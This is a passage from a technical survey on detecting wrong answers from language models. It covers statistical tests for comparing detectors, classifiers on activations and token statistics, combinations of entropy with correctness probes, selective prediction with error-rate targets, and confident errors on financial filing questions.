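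Showing that one detector is better than another is harder still. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 350 positive and 350 negative cases per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.85 from one of 0.90. This assumes that each detector gets its own sample. Researchers normally run both detectors on the same answers, which requires far fewer cases because an unusually hard set of answers lowers both AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the difference is 0.042 for independent samples, but 0.019 if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The detectors' separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

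*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provides a table for estimating this correlation when the scores follow normal distributions. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) presents a test that doesn't need that assumption. For each answer, the test calculates the share of answers in the opposite class that the detector ranks correctly relative to it. It then uses the variation in these shares to estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the areas.

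The paired bootstrap also estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two detectors' AUROCs, but does so by resampling. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original answers, with replacement, computes both AUROCs on it and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Rathmayr and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions to test whether averaging their probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads only the text, beats LettuceDetect alone. Averaging raised AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924, and the interval for the gain was 0.050 to 0.070, which is strong evidence that adding the probe's score helps.

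When a test set has several answers per question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, as Kirin's does. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap interval for the winning detector also doesn't account for how many others its developers tried on the same test data. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their test set. To estimate how much choosing the blending weight and the observer on that set inflated their results, they selected on one half of the data and tested on the other. The estimated inflation was only 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1.

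## One classifier on activations and token statistics together

Averaging two finished scores, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, gives each score the same weight on every answer. A single classifier trained on activations and token statistics together can be more flexible. For instance, it might learn to give little weight to a high token probability when certain entries in the activation vector are large.

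*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave an early full account of this design. Its main models (LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B) are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its main experiment separates two gains that later papers often report as one.

### From graded answers to a random forest

Liu and colleagues look for a function g that predicts the grade s of an answer y to a prompt x:

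g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y].

The function takes the model's answer as input but not the reference answer. It returns a confidence, so the risk score is one minus that confidence.

First, the model answers questions that have reference answers, with a few worked examples in the prompt. An automatic rule then grades each answer. For TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (questions about a passage), an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-1 word overlap with the reference is at least 0.3. Translations from the WMT-14 dataset must score more than 0.3 on BLEU, a similar measure. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, only the letter has to match.

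The detector then computes ten features from the answer's tokens: the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy, the same four statistics for the negative log-probability, and the mean and standard deviation of the probability. It computes the same ten for the question's tokens to measure how predictable the question's wording is. The internal features are the middle-layer activation vectors at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For LLaMA3-8B, this gives 2 × 4,096 + 20 = 8,212 features. Multiple-choice answers have only one token, so for MMLU the detector uses five output features (the sorted probabilities of the four letters and their entropy) and the activation vector at the answer.

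Seo and colleagues, in their study of question shortcuts, concatenate the two kinds of feature. Liu and colleagues keep all 20 output features but only 300 vector entries. They choose 100 entries by their weights in a lasso regression, a linear model that sets most weights to zero, 100 by mutual information with the label, and 100 by correlation with the label. A random forest, which averages 150 decision trees, then predicts whether the answer is correct. Each split in a tree is chosen from a random 45 of the 320 features, and on average about three of those 45 are output features.

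The middle layer generally worked better than the last. Adding the question's vector to the answer's helped little, which fits Wang's finding that probes improve when their input includes the answer tokens.

### Why the output might lose information

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using internal vectors. Consider an ordinary classifier that predicts a yes-or-no label Y from an input X and learns by minimising cross-entropy, the loss in the probe's training formula. With unlimited data and the freedom to represent any function, the best classifier is

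f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

and Y is then independent of X given f*(X). Every input with an output of 0.8 has an 80% chance of a positive label, so nothing further about the input, or about the classifier's internals, can improve the prediction.

This guarantee can fail if the training loss has a different minimiser. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any such loss, there is some distribution of data for which X still carries information about Y once the output is known. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two equally large groups of answers, and 95% of one group and 65% of the other are correct. The score is calibrated over the two groups together, but it is the same for both, while the internal vectors might differ between them.

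They argue that language models are in this position because pretraining teaches them to predict text, not to judge answers. The important mismatch, though, is more in the label than in the loss. Next-token training uses cross-entropy, so a perfectly trained model's output would summarise everything in the preceding text that bears on the next token. But the next token is a different variable from whether the answer is true. If a misconception follows a certain question 70% of the time in the training text, an ideal predictor gives it a probability of 0.7, even though it is false.

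The theorem therefore shows that the output can lose information about correctness. Only experiments can show whether real models lose it, whether their middle layers still hold it, and how much of it a small classifier can recover. A fixed model computes its activation vectors from the text, so strictly speaking they contain no information beyond the text and the model's weights. They are useful because the network has already related the text to what it learned in training, which a small classifier could not do itself.

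Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I2*, try to quantify how much a model's internal states add to what the question and answer reveal about correctness. They add at least Δ − ε, where Δ is the extra information about the true answer in the internal states compared with the output, and ε is the uncertainty about the true answer that remains once the question, the model's answer and whether that answer is correct are known. But the paper assumes that Δ is large, citing only earlier studies as support, and ε is small only when a question has few possible answers. Learning that "no" is wrong settles a yes-or-no question, but learning that Jeunet did not direct *Three Colors: Blue* leaves almost every other director possible. In cases like the second, the bound can be negative and therefore useless.

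*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's vectors into many separate features. Some features reliably track errors but not uncertainty, and suppressing them leaves the output unchanged, as one would expect if a network computes evidence of error that never reaches its output. Three other features, which track both errors and uncertainty, predicted correctness with an AUROC within 0.02 of entropy's. The findings held in two models of similar size.

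### The gain from labels and the gain from activations

Liu and colleagues also trained a forest on the output features alone, to separate the benefit of the activations from the benefit of training on labelled answers. Comparing the full detector only with an untrained score, such as mean entropy, would mix the two. In the table, the gain from labels is the difference between that forest and the best single output score. The gain from activations is the further rise when the forest also uses the entries of the activation vector.

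| Task | Model | Best single output score | Forest, output features | Forest, with activations | Gain from labels | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
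| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.064 | 0.140 |
| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| WMT-14 | Gemma-7B | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 | −0.005 | 0.021 |
| MMLU | Gemma-7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| MMLU | LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
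| MMLU | LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

Adding activations raised ROC-AUC in all 12 cases, each time by more than training on labels did. The median gain was 0.029 from activations and 0.012 from training on labels. Under the normal model from the previous section, the three ROC-AUCs for Gemma-7B on MMLU correspond to catching 36%, 42% and 53% of wrong answers at a 10% false positive rate. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, the figures are 58%, 60% and 63%.

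That last improvement, 0.013, is not much larger than the sampling error. The TriviaQA test set has 2,000 questions. If 30% of the answers are wrong and the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.006, roughly half the gain. The gain of 0.057 for Gemma-7B on MMLU, with about 1,200 test questions, is far too large to be sampling error.

The split between the two gains is approximate. The table uses the best single score, chosen after the results were known, but without labels nobody would know which score to use. On Gemma-7B's translations, mean entropy scored 0.811 and mean log-probability only 0.589, so labels help more than the table suggests. The gain from activations may be slightly too high, because the forests with activations had 150 trees of up to eight levels, while those without had 100 trees of up to four.

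LLaMA2-7B's large gains are somewhat suspect because they appear on the three tasks that Liu and colleagues graded by word overlap, while the same model gained only 0.021 on MMLU, where grading is exact. Perhaps its free-form answers varied more in length or format, which would affect the labels and be easy to detect from the vectors. MMLU doesn't have this problem, so its results are the most reliable in the table.

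One of the paper's examples of a confident error involves an incomplete answer key. Asked who had a number one hit in the 1970s with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero", LLaMA2-7B answered Paper Lace, and the two forests gave confidence scores of 0.82 and 0.83. The answer key lists only Bo Donaldson and the Heywoods, who topped the American chart, but Paper Lace had a number one with the song in Britain. In a genuine failure, Gemma-7B named *Rising Damp* as the sitcom in which Leonard Rossiter played a supermarket manager, although he played a landlord in it. Adding activations lowered the forest's confidence only from 0.93 to 0.86.

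How much activations appear to add also depends on what the output-only model includes. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a baseline with only log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.530, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the puzzle, hidden states added only 0.053, with a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.109. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for a different target, a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding hidden states to a trained baseline raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain just includes zero. The paper recommends that probe studies compare against a trained baseline on the same test cases by default.

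### Transfer to other questions

A forest given activations might learn only which subjects a model is bad at. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained on some MMLU subjects and tested on others, and trained on one of two question-answering datasets and tested on the other. The table gives the AUROC gain from adding activations, first when the training and test questions come from the same subject group or dataset, and then when they come from different ones.

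| Test questions | Training questions for transfer | Gemma-7B: same source | Gemma-7B: transfer | LLaMA3-8B: same source | LLaMA3-8B: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MMLU subjects | The other 17 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 17 MMLU subjects | The other 40 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | CoQA | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| CoQA | TriviaQA | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

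For Gemma-7B, almost all of the gain on MMLU remains when the detector is tested on subjects it wasn't trained on, which is good evidence that the forest learned more than which topics are hard. Most of the gain disappears for both models when the detector is trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on the other. After training on CoQA, Gemma-7B's full detector scored 0.861 on TriviaQA, no better than mean log-probability, which requires no training and scored 0.862. LLaMA2-7B kept its large gains whichever of the two datasets was used for training.

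Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of using activations outweigh the weaker transfer. That conclusion is reasonable for new subjects in a familiar format. For a new kind of question, the results for Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B give little reason to use activations unless new labels are available.

### Reading a closed model through an open one

The detector can use activations and token probabilities from a second, open model instead of the model that wrote the answer. The second model processes the question and the finished answer as a prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on open models that they treated as closed, using Gemma-7B to process the answers of both LLaMA models and LLaMA2-7B to process Gemma-7B's.

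On LLaMA2-7B's TriviaQA answers, features from Gemma-7B gave an AUROC of 0.925, better than the 0.897 from LLaMA2-7B's own features. Gemma-7B's features did badly on LLaMA3-8B's answers, with 0.843 on TriviaQA and 0.766 on MMLU, below the 0.853 and 0.791 reached by the best untrained scores from LLaMA3-8B's own output. Across the 12 cases, using features from a different model beat the random forest on the answering model's output features seven times, tied once and lost four times, three of them on LLaMA3-8B's answers.

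These results suggest that the method works more by having a second model assess the answer than by revealing the author model's knowledge. It should help most when the reader model has more knowledge than the author model, and larger readers did better in Liu and colleagues' tests. Even Gemma-2B, a much smaller reader, beat LLaMA2-7B's own output features. But all of these models are small, and the experiments do not show how well the method works on answers from a leading closed model.

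The reading model's own knowledge matters less if the model can compare the answer with a document. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven open-weight models as readers on RAGTruth, the collection of document-based responses that Rathmayr and colleagues also used. Their classifier combines 18 kinds of feature, including each head's attention to the source, the size of the residual stream at each layer, perplexity and word overlap. The readers ranged from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, but each one's best AUROC was between 0.814 and 0.837. On GPT-4's responses, the two best readers reached 0.849.

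On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark not included in the training data, AUROC fell to between 0.733 and 0.768. Singh and colleagues attribute these weak results to longer source documents. Their 18-feature classifier also seems no better than the previous section's logistic regression probe on averaged vectors. Averaged over the six generators, their largest reader had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.857 for that probe, although the two studies used different test responses.

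Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, uses no activations. A recurrent network processes 33 features for each word of a response, such as its overlap with the source, a separate model's prediction of whether the source supports the sentence, and the word's probability under a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The network detects individual unsupported words with an AUROC of 0.840, which is not comparable with scores for whole responses. In a single run, the text features alone reached 0.832 and the other features added only 0.013. This suggests that when a source document is available, much of the evidence is in the text.

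### HADEMIF

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HADEMIF*, use the two kinds of evidence for different jobs and train both parts together. A neural version of a decision tree processes the output features: the maximum, minimum and mean token probability, the entropy, two margins between the leading candidates, the size of the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and the agreement among three responses to the same question. It returns a risk R between 0 and 1. A small neural network processes the hidden state just before the logits and returns a value Mᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary. The two then adjust the model's probabilities:

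p̂(v) ∝ p(v) / Mᵥᴿ.

The hidden states determine which tokens become less likely, and the output features determine by how much. Suppose a model gives Jeunet a probability of 0.7 and Kieślowski 0.3, and their M values are 0.8 and 0.2. The probabilities stay the same if R is 0 and become 0.37 and 0.63 if R is 1.

Training needs reference answers but no hallucination labels. Both parts learn by minimising the ordinary next-token loss of the adjusted probabilities, on 2,000 questions for each short-answer task. Nothing therefore forces R to equal the probability of a wrong answer, although Zhou and colleagues interpret R that way.

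Most of the published results concern calibration. On Llama2-7B, averaged over five tasks with answers of a phrase or a sentence, HADEMIF reduced the expected calibration error from 0.118 to 0.070 and the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.182. Fine-tuning the language model as well lowered them to 0.058 and 0.178. Accuracy among the most confident half of the answers rose from 0.451 to 0.520 without fine-tuning, but self-consistency reached 0.513. On one of the five tasks, Natural Questions, self-consistency scored higher than HADEMIF, at 0.340 compared with 0.315.

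There is much less evidence on ranking. An appendix reports AUROCs for LLaMA-7B of 0.772 on Natural Questions and 0.843 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.740 and 0.836 for perplexity. These scores come from the tree alone, which uses only output features, so they don't measure how much the hidden states add to detection. The ablations vary the size of the two networks and the layer the detector uses, but they don't remove the hidden states. HADEMIF is also slow to run, mostly because it computes agreement between responses, which was its most informative output feature.

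### More elaborate fusion, and simpler probes

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *GENUINE*, avoid concatenation because they expect the high-dimensional hidden states to outweigh the probabilities. Their detector arranges the words of an answer in a tree by linking each word to the one it depends on grammatically. It groups the words once by probability and entropy and once by hidden states, then learns to merge the two groupings so that a few decisive words can count for more than the rest. They report AUROCs up to 29% higher than those of methods based on semantic entropy. But semantic entropy needs no labels, so this figure again mixes the gain from labels with the gain from activations.

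*ActMap* (2026) uses activations without the token probabilities. It records the activation vector at every layer for every generated token, compresses these vectors into a 12 × 32 × 128 array, and scores the array with a 2.4-million-parameter classifier. The array may retain some of the information in the token probabilities, since the last layer's vectors determine them.

Detectors probably do not need classifiers this complex. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared a regularised logistic regression on hidden states with twelve alternatives, on three models and three datasets of paired examples. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat all of them. Most of the signal was a shift of the average vector in one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired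 examples, which are more controlled than the answers a deployed detector would see. If the same holds for ordinary answers, a random forest is a poor choice of classifier, because it splits on one vector entry at a time and the direction may be spread over thousands of entries. In that case, Liu and colleagues' forests may have missed part of the signal in the activations.

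## Joining two scores: entropy and a correctness probe

A classifier with thousands of inputs is hard to fit on a few hundred labelled answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two already computed scores, entropy and the output of a correctness probe. It evaluates the combined score by AUROC and by whether a system that withholds risky answers can keep its error rate at a chosen level.

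### The two scores

The first score measures uncertainty in the output. Phillips and colleagues compute semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question. They also try two scores that take less compute: the mean negative log-probability of a single answer, and a semantic entropy probe. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the prompt's vector whether the semantic entropy would be above the median, so it needs no sampling once trained.

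The second score comes from a correctness probe, a logistic regression on the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. Before the model generates an answer, the probe predicts the probability that the answer will be correct. Another logistic regression, with the three-parameter form given in the first section, combines one minus this probability with the entropy score.

The experiments use 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical multiple-choice questions rewritten without the choices). Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answer the questions, and a language model grades the answers. For each model and dataset, 700 answers are used to train the probe and the regression that combines the two scores, 150 to set thresholds, and 150 for testing.

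Neither score is better for every model. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between the two scores.

| Model | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |

With 150 test answers, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.025 to 0.045, so it is uncertain which of the two scores performs better for any one model.

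*Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) had already reported moderate correlations between detection methods across six models and six datasets. In its tests, a simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods. Methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage there only on questions that test knowledge. TriviaQA tests knowledge, yet the probe scored higher than semantic entropy for Qwen.

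### Wrong answers with zero entropy

Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers have a semantic entropy at or near zero because the samples agree, but some of these answers are wrong. No entropy threshold can separate wrong answers from correct ones with the same entropy. The probe's scores for these answers vary, and the wrong ones often get a higher risk score.

Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation excludes these repeated errors. The probe can help because it was trained on graded answers to detect internal states that tend to precede a mistake. However, the evidence for this is a scatter plot for one model, with no AUROC for the zero-entropy answers alone. The next section covers a study of financial questions that measures confident errors separately.

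### How correlation limits the gain

Two scores help each other most when their mistakes are unrelated. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, work this out for medical tests. Suppose that both scores follow the normal model from the section on ROC-AUC, with distances d₁ and d₂ between the class means. If the scores have a correlation of ρ within each class, the best weighted sum has a distance of

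d = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

Detectors with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 have distances of 1.19 and 0.95. If their scores are uncorrelated within each class, the combination has a distance d of 1.53 and an AUROC of about 0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, d is 1.26 and the AUROC is about 0.81, barely better than the first detector alone. The gain disappears when the correlation ρ equals d₂/d₁, here 0.80, because the second score then adds no information to the first. Reaching an AUROC of 0.90 would require a correlation of about −0.3, meaning that wrong answers with a low risk score from one detector tend to get a high one from the other.

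Medical researchers have run into this limit when combining biomarkers. Pinsky and Zhu (*Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, 2011) tried to explain why 27 further markers for ovarian cancer added little to the main one, though many were predictive by themselves. They concluded that a positively correlated marker is unlikely to raise AUROC much, even if it is good alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data*, 2024) simulated three markers with AUROCs of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.77 and correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. The best combination had an AUROC of only 0.86.

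The correlations in the TriviaQA table can't go straight into the formula, because Phillips and colleagues computed them over correct and wrong answers together. Both scores tend to be higher for wrong answers, and this alone makes them correlated in the pooled data. With a base rate of π, the pooled correlation under the normal model is

[ρ + π(1 − π)d₁d₂] / √{[1 + π(1 − π)d₁²][1 + π(1 − π)d₂²]}.

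With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the detectors with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 have a pooled correlation of 0.22 even if their scores are uncorrelated within each class. Solving for ρ gives rough estimates of the within-class correlation for the four models and of the AUROC that the best combination should reach.

| Model | Estimated correlation within each class | Predicted AUROC of the best combination | Measured AUROC of the combination |
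|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.796 |

The predictions are approximate, since semantic entropy has many ties at zero and is far from normally distributed. Still, the measured AUROC is lower than predicted in all four cases. For Llama and Ministral it is also lower than the AUROC of semantic entropy alone, which shouldn't happen with good weights, because the merging regression could set the probe's weight to zero.

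### Too much weight on the probe

The same thing happens on the other datasets. Combining the probe with semantic entropy gave a higher AUROC than the probe alone in all 12 model-dataset pairs, by 0.031 on average. It gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only five, with an average change of −0.005. Adding the probe to the two scores that take less compute raised AUROC in 10 and 9 of the 12 pairs. Phillips and colleagues describe the improvements over entropy-only baselines as consistent, which is fair for those two scores but not for semantic entropy, the strongest baseline.

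The gain over log-probability comes almost entirely from the probe, since adding log-probability to the probe raised its AUROC by only 0.004 on average. In these experiments, entropy added more to the probe than log-probability did, but it required ten extra samples, while log-probability required none.

The merging regression's training probably explains much of the problem. The regression was fitted to the probe's scores on the same 700 answers that had trained the probe, so it gave the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this as a mild optimistic bias, which strong regularisation reduces but does not eliminate. Because the test answers are separate, the bias does not inflate the reported AUROCs and more likely makes the combination look worse than it could be.

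The clearest example is Ministral on MedicalQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. Replacing the regression with a small neural network lowered the combination's AUROC further, to 0.581. The obvious thing to try would be the out-of-fold probe scores described in the first section, which require no new labels.

### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

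Selective prediction means answering only when the risk score is at or below a threshold and abstaining otherwise. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against rejections. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

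In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) report that their image classifier was wrong on 29% of all images, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. They summarise the risk-coverage curve by its area, which is the average selective risk over all thresholds. Even a perfect confidence ranking leaves some area under the curve, because a system that answers everything must include its errors, so they subtract that minimum. The remainder is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC), and lower is better.

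The ten invented answers from the section on ROC-AUC show the calculation. The combined detector ranks four correct answers as safest, then a wrong one, two correct ones and three wrong ones. As coverage rises from one answer to ten, its selective risk is

0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 3/9, 4/10,

with an average of 0.149. A perfect ranking would have zeros in the fifth and sixth places and an average of 0.113, so the excess area is 0.037. For the output-only detector, counting its tie as half, it is 0.136.

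Comparisons between systems need equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate, without improving any decisions. On average, random withholding doesn't change selective risk, so it doesn't improve the risk-coverage curve.

### Keeping to a strict error target

An operator usually wants a particular error rate, say at most 10% among the answers people see. Phillips and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which the observed error rate on the 150 calibration answers is no more than the target, and then measure the error rate on the test answers. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average absolute gap between the target and the measured rate, for targets from 5% to 30%:

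TCE = average over α of |R_test(α) − α|.

Ministral's results on BioASQ show why this can differ from AUROC. About half of its answers were wrong, and semantic entropy ranked them with an AUROC of 0.811. Under the normal model, a detector with that AUROC could let Ministral answer 25% of the questions with an error rate of 15%. But with the entropy-based scores, the error rate never fell to 15% at any useful coverage, and when Phillips and colleagues set a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

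A group of confident errors can produce this result. Suppose a model gives 150 answers, half of them wrong, and 50 have zero entropy, of which 10 are wrong. If entropy correctly orders 80% of the pairs of right and wrong answers among the other 100, the AUROC is 0.82. But no entropy threshold can separate the 50 zero-entropy answers, so a system that answers anything must accept all of them, including the 20% that are wrong. If a probe then ranks those 50 with an AUROC of 0.75 within the group, the overall AUROC rises only to 0.84, but under the normal model the half that the probe ranks as safer has an error rate of about 9%.

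On BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved its excess area from 0.132 to 0.114 and its TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. This fits the idea that the probe helps most among the answers that look safest. But the differences are small compared with the standard errors of about 0.03 for semantic entropy's excess area and TCE, so one dataset with 150 test answers cannot establish that idea.

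Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the excess area in seven of the 12 cases and TCE in five. For Qwen on TriviaQA, which Phillips and colleagues use to illustrate zero-entropy errors, the excess area fell from 0.094 to 0.046, but TCE rose from 0.045 to 0.077. The evidence that combining the two scores helps meet error targets is therefore weaker than the Ministral example suggests.

They name semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe raised the excess area from 0.206 to 0.224 and TCE from 0.411 to 0.494. They attribute this to the questions being hard, which makes the probe harder to calibrate. The models got only 17% to 23% right, so each probe had about 120 to 165 correct answers to learn from. Overweighting the probe is probably another cause.

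TCE also penalises an error rate of 5% as much as one of 25% when the target is 15%, and it doesn't reward coverage. If a system answers nothing, TCE uses its base error rate instead. For Gemma on MedicalQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.701 to 0.789, but TCE worsened from 0.519 to 0.657, the same value as abstaining on every question at every target. Gemma was wrong on 83% of these questions, so under the normal model a detector with an AUROC of 0.789 could reach an error rate of 30% only by answering about 3% of them, or four or five questions in the test set.

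### Observed error rates and guarantees

A threshold that meets the target on calibration data may miss it on new questions, and Phillips and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. If 40 calibration answers pass a threshold and two of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes choosing the highest threshold at which the upper confidence bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, meets the target. This is safer but needs more data. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to be 95% confident that the error rate at one fixed threshold is at most 5%.

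Choosing the highest threshold that looks safe is also risky, because selective risk can fall as well as rise when the system answers more. In the ten-answer example, it is 1/5 after five answers and 1/7 after seven. The search can therefore stop at a threshold where the measured risk is low only by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which a rule of this type exceeds its target on average, even though it includes a small safety margin.

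Their remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and lets the search go only slightly beyond it. For example, if the starting threshold answers 40% of questions with an error rate of 5%, and the target is 10%, the search can move the threshold past at most 20 more of 1,000 calibration answers. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one set can still miss the target.

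### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

A system can also pass a risky question to a larger model instead of abstaining. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a detector accepts 60 of its answers, 48 of them correct. If the system abstains on the rest, the user gets 48 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 40 unanswered questions. If it passes those 40 to a larger model that gets 28 right, the user gets 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The larger model adds right answers but doubles the errors in this example, so abstaining is better where a wrong answer is much worse than none.

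The correctness probe's score is available before the answer, which suits early routing. Phillips and colleagues say their gains require only a single forward pass. This is true when the correctness probe is joined with the semantic entropy probe, but not when it is joined with semantic entropy itself. Joining the two probes raised the correctness probe's AUROC by 0.012 on average.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router of this kind. A small network reads the question's middle-layer vectors while the model begins its answer, and the router sends high-risk questions to a stronger model or a slower method such as document retrieval. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 from the question and answer together. Waiting for the answer therefore improves detection but delays routing.

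Bhatnagar and colleagues don't test the complete router, so they don't measure the benefit of handing over questions. They report that accuracy on this dataset rises from 85.7% to 91.6% when the system withholds the riskiest 20% of answers. But the model's accuracy is 56.7% according to their own label counts, and withholding a fifth of the answers could raise that to at most 71%, even with a perfect detector.

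## Confident errors in financial question answering

Phillips and colleagues found hints that a probe helps most with detecting wrong answers that a model repeats every time, but they had only 150 test answers per dataset. Wang tests this with about 6,100 questions on company filings, and compares the probe with each output signal alone and with a trained combination of them.

### The questions and the grading rule

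Most of the questions come from a dataset by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, who hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. One question asks how the number of vested shares at Garmin changed from 2005 to 2006. The text gives the total fair value of the vested shares (9,413 in 2006 and 8,249 in 2005), and a table gives the average fair value of an option ($20.01 and $9.48). The model has to find these four numbers among many others and calculate

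9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48 ≈ 470.4 − 870.1 = −399.7.

The other dataset, *TAT-QA* (2021), also combines tables and text from financial reports. Wang uses 1,138 of its questions, which are shorter and need less calculation.

Three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answer the questions. Each writes out its reasoning and ends with a number. Wang accepts an answer if it falls within the 2% tolerance from the first section, either as given or after being multiplied or divided by 100 or 1,000. An answer with the wrong sign always counts as an error, so 399.7 would be an error. About 60% of the accepted FinQA answers match only after rescaling, nearly always because the answer key has a decimal where the model gave a percentage. In about 1% of FinQA answers, the match depends on the unit. When Wang regraded all of these as errors, the main result stayed the same or became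 slightly stronger.

### Correctness crossed with agreement

Wang drew eight more answers to a question and counted how many matched the original. An answer is "confident" if all eight match and "unsure" otherwise. To save compute, Wang did this for every wrong answer but only 1,500 of the correct FinQA answers, and weighted those 1,500 to represent the rest.

| Model | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Unsure and correct | Unsure and wrong |
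|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
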